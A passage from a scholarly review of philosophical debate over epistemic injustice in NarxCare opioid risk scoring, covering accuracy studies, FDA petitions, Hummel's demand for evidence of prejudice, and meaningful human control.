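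### Whether a better system could reduce prejudice

Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, argues that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms also apply to human judgement, and that formal systems offer a way to correct it. A formal system can be transparent, treat like cases alike and give the same result when rerun. Burns asks whether anyone could examine an individual doctor's biases in the same way, including those behind her past decisions.

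The argument depends on Burns's definition of a "rigorous" system as one that people can question at least as fully and accurately as they would reasonably expect to question a person doing the same job. Burns concedes that current opioid programs may not meet this standard, but sees no reason why developers could not build one that did. Rigour would be necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, and developers would still have to consider the law, power relations and the effects on patients.

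The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied gives Burns some support. Because it applied one rule to everybody, the researchers could measure its bias, find the cause and test a correction. It is hard to imagine anyone doing the same with a hospital's doctors.

NarxCare has also moved some way towards Burns's standard since Pozzi first wrote about it, because its clients can now see the inputs and weights. In her dissertation, Pozzi considers doctors who know that a system has left out something important about a patient's social circumstances. They cannot tell how the missing information should change the result, so at best they can reject the result. Doctors can now do more than this when a Narx Score is based on a simple error in the record. With the ranking tables, a doctor could leave out the prescriptions for Kathryn's dogs and work out roughly what her score should have been.

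Pozzi's published reply addresses only Gillett and Nguyen, not Burns's proposal to improve systems like the opioid scores. She says in it that she does not intend to discourage the general use of machine learning in clinical practice, so she and Burns are not divided over medical machine learning as a whole. In her original paper, she concludes that using machine learning to identify patients at risk of drug abuse is not legitimate, and in her reply she warns against quick technological solutions to the opioid crisis. She does not make clear in either whether a fully transparent score would change her mind.

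Her later work comes closer to an answer. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that some of what a doctor needs to know about pain can come only from the patient, so developers cannot solve the problem by adjusting the inputs or collecting more representative data. They contrast this with radiology, where the patient's testimony may matter less. Burns could accept this, since Burns wants formal systems to supplement what patients and doctors know, not replace it.

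Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, go further and consider a system that works well. They imagine a program that recommends treatment for blood clots in the lung, performs about as well as doctors and has been in routine use for over five years. A 75-year-old patient with a small clot and a history of bleeding has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding. The program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient.

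Pozzi and her co-authors reject any general rule that a doctor who disagrees with the program should defer to it, overrule it or ask a colleague to decide. They argue that the disagreement can be valuable, because the program can compare the patient with many similar cases, while the doctor can learn things from the patient that the program cannot process.

This suggests that a good score helps patients only if their doctors can safely disagree with it, a reply to Burns that Pozzi has not spelled out. Doctors who prescribe opioids in the United States often feel they cannot, and publishing the formula would not change that. Burns is probably right that a better score could reduce some prejudice, but a more trusted score would also make it harder for a wrongly flagged patient to be believed.

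### From diagnosis to remedy

Pozzi's paper on testimonial injustice offers no solutions. Ferlito and De Proost try to supply one in *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice in medical machine learning*. Ubuntu is a Southern African concept that emphasises the close connections between people. They propose using it to encourage community involvement and forward-looking responsibility, which means asking who should put things right rather than who is to blame. They also complain that the debate has mostly ignored ideas from outside Europe and North America. Their approach suits Pozzi's claim that the injustice is structural, because if no single doctor can correct a score, people have to share the responsibility for correcting it.

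De Proost and Pozzi have since worked on the problem together in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (2024), where they ask when patients are right to distrust a hospital. They start from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, in which distrusting someone means believing that she has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it. A person feels betrayed when a friend forgets to feed her pets, rather than just disappointed as she would be if her dishwasher broke, because the friend had promised.

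Hawley applied this only to individuals. De Proost and Pozzi extend it to institutions and make two changes. First, people can distrust an institution while still relying on it, because patients who need care often have nowhere else to go. Second, distrust can be justified when an institution lacks a commitment it ought to have, such as a commitment to treat everyone properly. Both changes seem to fit Kathryn, who still needed doctors after two of her providers had turned her away.

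This paper also gives a more moderate answer to Gillett's question about what the machine adds. De Proost and Pozzi accept that hierarchies, jargon and changing procedures already make large hospitals hard for patients to understand. In their view, machine learning adds a further difficulty, which matters most when a patient's condition is not visible and she needs to know what information could change the decision. They want institutions to acknowledge the wrongs they have done, adapt their rules to individual patients and learn to value patients' differences. They call these measures only "first building blocks". A hospital could adopt all of them and still be unable to correct a NarxCare score, because the score comes from a private company and the records from a state database.

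Pozzi's other proposals concern how developers design systems. In *Machine learning for mental health diagnosis*, Pozzi and De Proost (2024) respond to an article by Ugar and Malele on diagnostic tools in sub-Saharan Africa. Some communities there have their own ways of understanding experiences that Western psychiatry would classify as illness. One South African example is *ukuthwasa*, a calling to become a traditional healer. If developers build in only the Western categories, the system cannot recognise the others, however clearly a patient explains them. Pozzi and De Proost identify this as contributory injustice, the concept from Dotson that Hardalupas also uses. They recommend that designers actively look for views that challenge their own, applying what the philosopher José Medina calls "epistemic friction". Western psychiatry could dismiss these communities' ideas without software,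 but software would make the dismissal more systematic.

Pozzi's most developed design proposal appears in her dissertation, where she discusses Karim, a chatbot that offers mental health support to vulnerable people. She argues that designers should treat epistemic participation (roughly, the ability to contribute what one knows and be taken seriously) as a capability that a system must protect. She adds this capability to Capability Sensitive Design, an existing method that combines conceptual analysis, empirical research with the people affected, and technical work. She completed only the conceptual part and writes that turning her framework into usable design requirements will take further research.

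She has since become more cautious about participation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that inviting patients to take part does not guarantee them justice or control. Patients whom doctors have repeatedly dismissed may lose confidence in what they know, or may decide that speaking is pointless and say as little as possible. Designers may also fit the views they collect from patients into a problem they have already defined. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call for research funding and for regulation of large technology companies to shift power over these systems towards patients and health professionals.

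These are long-term changes, but Kathryn's needs were more immediate. She needed someone to correct her record, and doctors who could treat her without fearing for their licences. Pozzi's analysis of legal pressure supports both remedies more directly than her work on design does.

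## Whether the charge needs evidence of prejudice and error

Correcting Kathryn's record would fix an error whether or not anyone had committed an epistemic injustice against her. Hummel, a philosopher at the University of Lucerne, argues that critics seldom provide the evidence needed to show that someone had. In an August 2026 article, he accepts Fricker's theory and thinks epistemic injustice probably happens in medicine, but he objects that writers on medical AI, including Pozzi, tend to presume it. He wants evidence on whether an injustice took place and, if so, whether it makes using the system wrong overall.

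### Prejudice and relevant knowledge

For Fricker, a prejudice is a judgement that resists counterevidence, usually because the person who holds it is emotionally invested in it. Hummel infers that a critic must show that such a judgement caused a doctor to discount a patient's word. Evidence of automation bias, which Nguyen emphasised, does not show this, because a doctor who trusts computers too much may do so with every patient and may change her mind as soon as someone shows her that a score is wrong. Some theories, such as Anderson's account of institutions, replace prejudice with another feature, and Hummel asks critics who use them to show that this feature is present.

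He also requires the speaker to know something relevant. This condition comes from Byskov, as does the test Pozzi applies to doctors, which concerns whether someone is affected by a decision. Airline passengers care a great deal about the flight, but a pilot does them no injustice by not asking them how to fly the plane.

A patient in pain knows much more about her pain than a passenger knows about flying, and she normally knows whether she takes her pills as prescribed. But a good statistical model might predict her risk of becoming addicted or dying of an overdose better than she can. Pozzi uses misuse, addiction and the risk of either fairly interchangeably. If Hummel is right, she needs to distinguish them, because the patient's authority is different for each.

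### Defining a problem and solving it

Hummel proposes separating two stages of medical work. People first construct a problem by deciding what counts as a disease, which outcomes matter and what to aim for. They can ask whether a tool helps with that problem only after they have constructed it. The answer depends on how accurate the tool is and whether it improves care.

Pozzi claims that the score changes the meaning of addiction, and so how the problem is defined. Hummel agrees that this could happen, since doctors may start to treat fewer prescriptions as the goal if a program reduces prescribing. But he thinks people can notice such a shift and reverse it, so he asks whether the definition is still open to revision.

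The meaning of risk still seems open to dispute among professionals. Buonora, Axson and colleagues (2023), in *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*, write that policymakers, police and hospitals once assumed that fewer opioid prescriptions would mean fewer deaths. Heroin and illicit fentanyl have driven the later waves of overdoses, and doctors have begun to question that assumption. Their doubts count against the idea that software has settled the meaning of risk for everyone, but they do not help a patient whose doctor still reads a high score as a sign of addiction.

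The distinction also limits what accuracy studies can show about Pozzi's hermeneutical argument. A score could predict overdose deaths perfectly while doctors misread "likely to die of an overdose" as "addicted". To detect this, researchers would have to ask doctors what they think a high score means, and no researchers did so in the NarxCare studies below.

### How accurate the scores are

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) independently tested the Narx Score for narcotics in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid*. They recruited 1,523 adults collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and compared each person's score with their answers to ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use.

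| Share of all participants | Low Narx Score | Moderate or high Narx Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk on the questionnaire | 37% | 17.2% |
| Moderate or high risk on the questionnaire | 13.4% | about 32% (the remainder) |

The two measures agreed for about 69% of people. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.35, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The questionnaire put 54.2% of participants at low risk, and the score flagged nearly a third of them, or 17.2% of all participants. Buonora and colleagues describe this as a 17% false positive rate, but that rate should be a share of the low-risk group, not of all participants.

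People who reported a disability had about three times the odds of being wrongly flagged, and people in worse pain were also at higher risk of this error. People the score missed reported more past overdoses and more use of other substances.

Cochran and colleagues nevertheless recommend the score as a first screening step and credit it with 86.5% accuracy. They seem to reach this figure by counting the false positives as useful, on the grounds that these patients may need help with unmanaged pain. That makes sense if a pharmacist responds to a flag by asking about pain, but Kathryn's hospital responded by stopping her pain relief.

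The researchers judged the score against patients' own answers to a questionnaire. If some participants hid their drug use, the score is better than it looks. But a doctor who cited this study as a reason to believe the score over her patients would be relying on the honesty of similar patients.

Bamboo Health (2021) welcomed the study in a press release, which quoted the company's president as saying that the research confirmed NarxCare's ability to help assess "a patient's risk of unintentional overdose death". The study had not measured overdose deaths, and it had tested a Narx Score rather than the Overdose Risk Score. The company also repeated that nobody should use its scores as the sole justification for refusing medication. Buonora and colleagues, who are clinicians and researchers, think such refusals are probably happening already. They warn that a false alarm could cause the harm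 it predicts, because patients whose doctors abandon them or force them off opioids run a higher risk of overdose.

In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive in these studies and did about as well as simpler "red flag" methods. Nobody had compared its accuracy across groups of patients or measured whether using it benefited patients.

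McElfresh and colleagues contrast it with STORM, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration built to predict overdoses and suicides. Its developers tested it on 1,135,601 patients, and researchers later ran randomised evaluations of its effects. The developers also checked how well STORM predicts for different groups, and found that it does less well for veterans who are older, female or not white. Several of the article's authors work for the Department of Veterans Affairs, so they are not neutral about STORM, but the comparison still shows that such testing is feasible.

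In the newest study, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI* (2026), Wang, Stofer and colleagues tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score from the company's published description, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The company reports a precision of 0.75, meaning 75% of the people its model flags have the outcome it predicts. The rebuilt models had a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing. They also caution that the figures are not directly comparable, because their models predicted addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses, not overdose deaths.

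The rarity of these outcomes could explain most of the gap. By the company's figures, its model flags 57% of people who die of an overdose and 19% of those who don't. Those rates give a precision of 75% only if half of the people tested had died of an overdose. In the California data, about 1% of patients had the outcome, so the same rates would give a precision of about 3%. In the insurance data, about one person in nine had it, which would give a precision of about 27%. Both results fall within the range that Wang and colleagues found, so their study is weak evidence that the company concealed anything. But it suggests that the 75% figure is a poor guide to the model's precision in an ordinary clinic, where almost no one with a high score will die of an overdose.

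### What regulators have done

The Center for U.S. Policy's petition asked the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and remove it from the market. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), the petitioners argued that the software had "altered the practice of medicine" and denied patients treatment they might need. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the FDA rejected the petition that July because it was "not within the scope" of the petition process. The decision was procedural and did not settle whether the scores are safe or accurate.

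Buonora and colleagues read 2022 FDA guidance as implying that NarxCare is a medical device and needs review. Wang and colleagues point out that the FDA counts software as a device if it gives a risk score for a disease, yet NarxCare's makers have still not had to supply the evidence such a device would need.

### Why Hummel still finds an injustice

Hummel demands evidence but still concludes that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice. The score is wrong in many cases, and Cochran's team found that its errors affect people with disabilities and severe pain more than others. Patients and doctors therefore know relevant things that the score doesn't reflect. Hummel argues that because the programs are in practice mandatory, clinics discredit patients and doctors despite what they know.

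This meets the requirement of relevant knowledge, but Hummel has not shown that prejudice was the cause. Sicker people see more doctors and fill more prescriptions, so a score could be wrong about them without anyone being prejudiced. His verdict therefore looks premature by the standard he sets for Pozzi.

It might be better to look for the resistance to evidence in the institution. Suppose a hospital has good reason to think that a score is unreliable for disabled patients, but keeps using it and gives them no way to challenge it. The hospital is then ignoring counterevidence about a social group, much as a prejudiced person does, even if none of its doctors dislikes disabled people. This approach would suit Pozzi, who already relies on Anderson's account of institutions. She would also no longer need to rely on disputed claims about the score's inputs. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio still write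 in 2026 that criminal records, sexual assault and distance travelled feed directly into the score, although the company denies using them. The findings on disability and pain are stronger evidence.

### If the score were accurate

The case against NarxCare would look different if the score rarely made mistakes. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients misuse opioids. If all 1,000 deny it, 90% of them are telling the truth. The score flags 80 patients who misuse opioids and 90 who do not, so 53% of the flagged patients are telling the truth.

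A much better score might flag 95 patients who misuse the drugs and only 9 who do not. Now about 9% of the flagged patients are telling the truth, and a doctor who doubts them is usually right. Existing scores seem to be nowhere near this. With the error rates from Cochran's study, a score would flag about 71 of the patients who misuse opioids and 285 of those who do not, so 80% of flagged patients would be honest. (This is only a rough guide, because being at risk according to a questionnaire is not the same as misusing a prescription.)

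Hummel thinks a very accurate score may involve no injustice, because patients would no longer have relevant knowledge on the point in question. That can't be quite right in this example. The 95 patients who misuse opioids know that they do and are lying about it, and the nine honest patients also know the truth. A better claim is that a flagged patient's denial no longer deserves much credibility.

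Pozzi has largely conceded this by allowing doctors to disregard a patient whom they have "valid reasons" to distrust. A doctor who knows that 91% of flagged patients are misusing their medication seems to have a valid reason for doubt, at least until she learns more about the individual patient.

A remark in Pozzi's dissertation seems to point the other way. She writes that the system is central to how a doctor judges credibility "regardless of whether the score is accurate in a particular case". But this only describes the score's influence, and influence is not always unjust. An X-ray of a broken bone also affects whether a doctor believes that her patient is in pain. The remark is more convincing as a point about luck, since a doctor who defers to an untested score has treated her patient badly even if the score turns out to be right. That is a reason to test scores, and it would not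 apply to a score that had passed.

Part of Pozzi's charge still holds. The nine honest patients are in a worse position than any one of the 90 was, because their doctors now have very good reason to doubt them. A doctor does them no testimonial injustice by starting out sceptical, but she might if a patient offered to show that the record included prescriptions for the patient's dogs and she refused to look, because refusing counterevidence is what Fricker means by prejudice.

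The score also doesn't measure pain. All 104 flagged patients might be in severe pain, including the 95 who misuse their medication. A doctor who stops believing what they say about their pain is going beyond what the score measures. Hummel should agree, because he thinks an AI system can earn authority only over narrow, well-defined questions. Pozzi's hermeneutical argument also still holds, because a score is accurate only relative to a definition of misuse, and patients may have had no say in that definition.

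An accurate score could also protect patients. In the example, 891 of the 896 patients without a flag are telling the truth, and a low score might persuade a prejudiced doctor to believe one of them. Hummel welcomes this kind of use but admits that needing a machine's score to be believed may be a symptom of injustice.

### Whether human control requires epistemic justice

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio make a broader case for listening to patients, based on the theory of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. Under that theory, the whole system, including its software, users and rules, must respond to people's reasons.

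Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which epistemic injustice can keep a patient's reasons from reaching the system:

- **Objectification:** doctors treat the patient as a source of data and not as someone with something to tell them. Kathryn's hospital relied on her prescription record without giving her a chance to explain it.
- **Loss of capacity:** repeated dismissals wear down a patient's confidence in what she knows. The comparison is with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw differently from boys because they have absorbed expectations about how girls behave.
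- **Self-silencing:** a patient who could say more only confirms or denies symptoms, because she expects the doctor to find the rest irrelevant. Dotson calls this testimonial smothering.

The evidence for objectification, loss of capacity and self-silencing is uneven. Kathryn's case illustrates objectification. For the loss of capacity, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite Hildebran's interviews with clinicians and add that it is "easy to imagine" patients finding it harder to fight back. They also call it "not too far-fetched to assume" that patients silence themselves. Both suggestions are plausible, but Hummel wants suppositions like these tested.

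Hummel has a separate objection to tying control to epistemic justice. Medical ethics usually recognises several principles: respecting patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. When these conflict, people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Justice does not automatically take priority. Doctors sometimes give a beneficial treatment against a patient's will, and at other times respect a dying patient's refusal of chemotherapy. Hummel argues that an epistemic injustice might likewise be wrong in itself but acceptable on balance.

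Suppose a drowsy patient says she has taken no opioids, but a doctor disbelieves her out of prejudice and gives her naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The doctor has wronged her as a knower, but giving the naloxone may still have been the right decision, because an untreated overdose could kill her.

This example helps Hummel more than his own do. In his, the doctor overrides what a patient wants, which she can do after hearing the patient out and believing every word. Discounting what a patient says is different, because it removes information the doctor needs to weigh the principles. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio can therefore reply that epistemic justice is part of how people reach a good balance, as well as one of the things they balance. The reply shows that good decisions usually depend on epistemic justice, though the naloxone case suggests they do not always. They call epistemic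 justice a "condition" for control in their title, but in the text they also call it an "important enabler", which is easier to defend.

The objection currently makes little practical difference for NarxCare. Its scores would need to bring some benefit to outweigh an injustice to patients, and neither McElfresh's team nor Buonora's could find a study showing that the scores improve patients' health.

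### When asking for evidence shuts patients out

Hummel recognizes that his own demand for evidence could hide injustice. People with fibromyalgia have lasting pain although standard tests find nothing wrong. If a hospital accepts only test results as evidence, it will never discover that it has been ignoring these patients. Researchers also have to know about a kind of injustice before they can look for it, and the injustice itself may have kept them from hearing of it. He concludes that standards of evidence should be flexible and provisional, but that some evidence is always necessary. He leaves others to decide what would count.

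Researchers could run an experiment in which they give doctors case histories that differ only in the risk score and the patient's race or disability, then ask how much they believe the patient. This would test whether the score acts as a marker of trustworthiness and whether prejudice adds to its effect. It would miss patients who silence themselves, because they give no testimony to disbelieve. To learn about them, researchers would have to interview people with high scores and take their answers seriously. Cochran and colleagues have already done something similar by using what patients said about themselves as the standard for judging the score.
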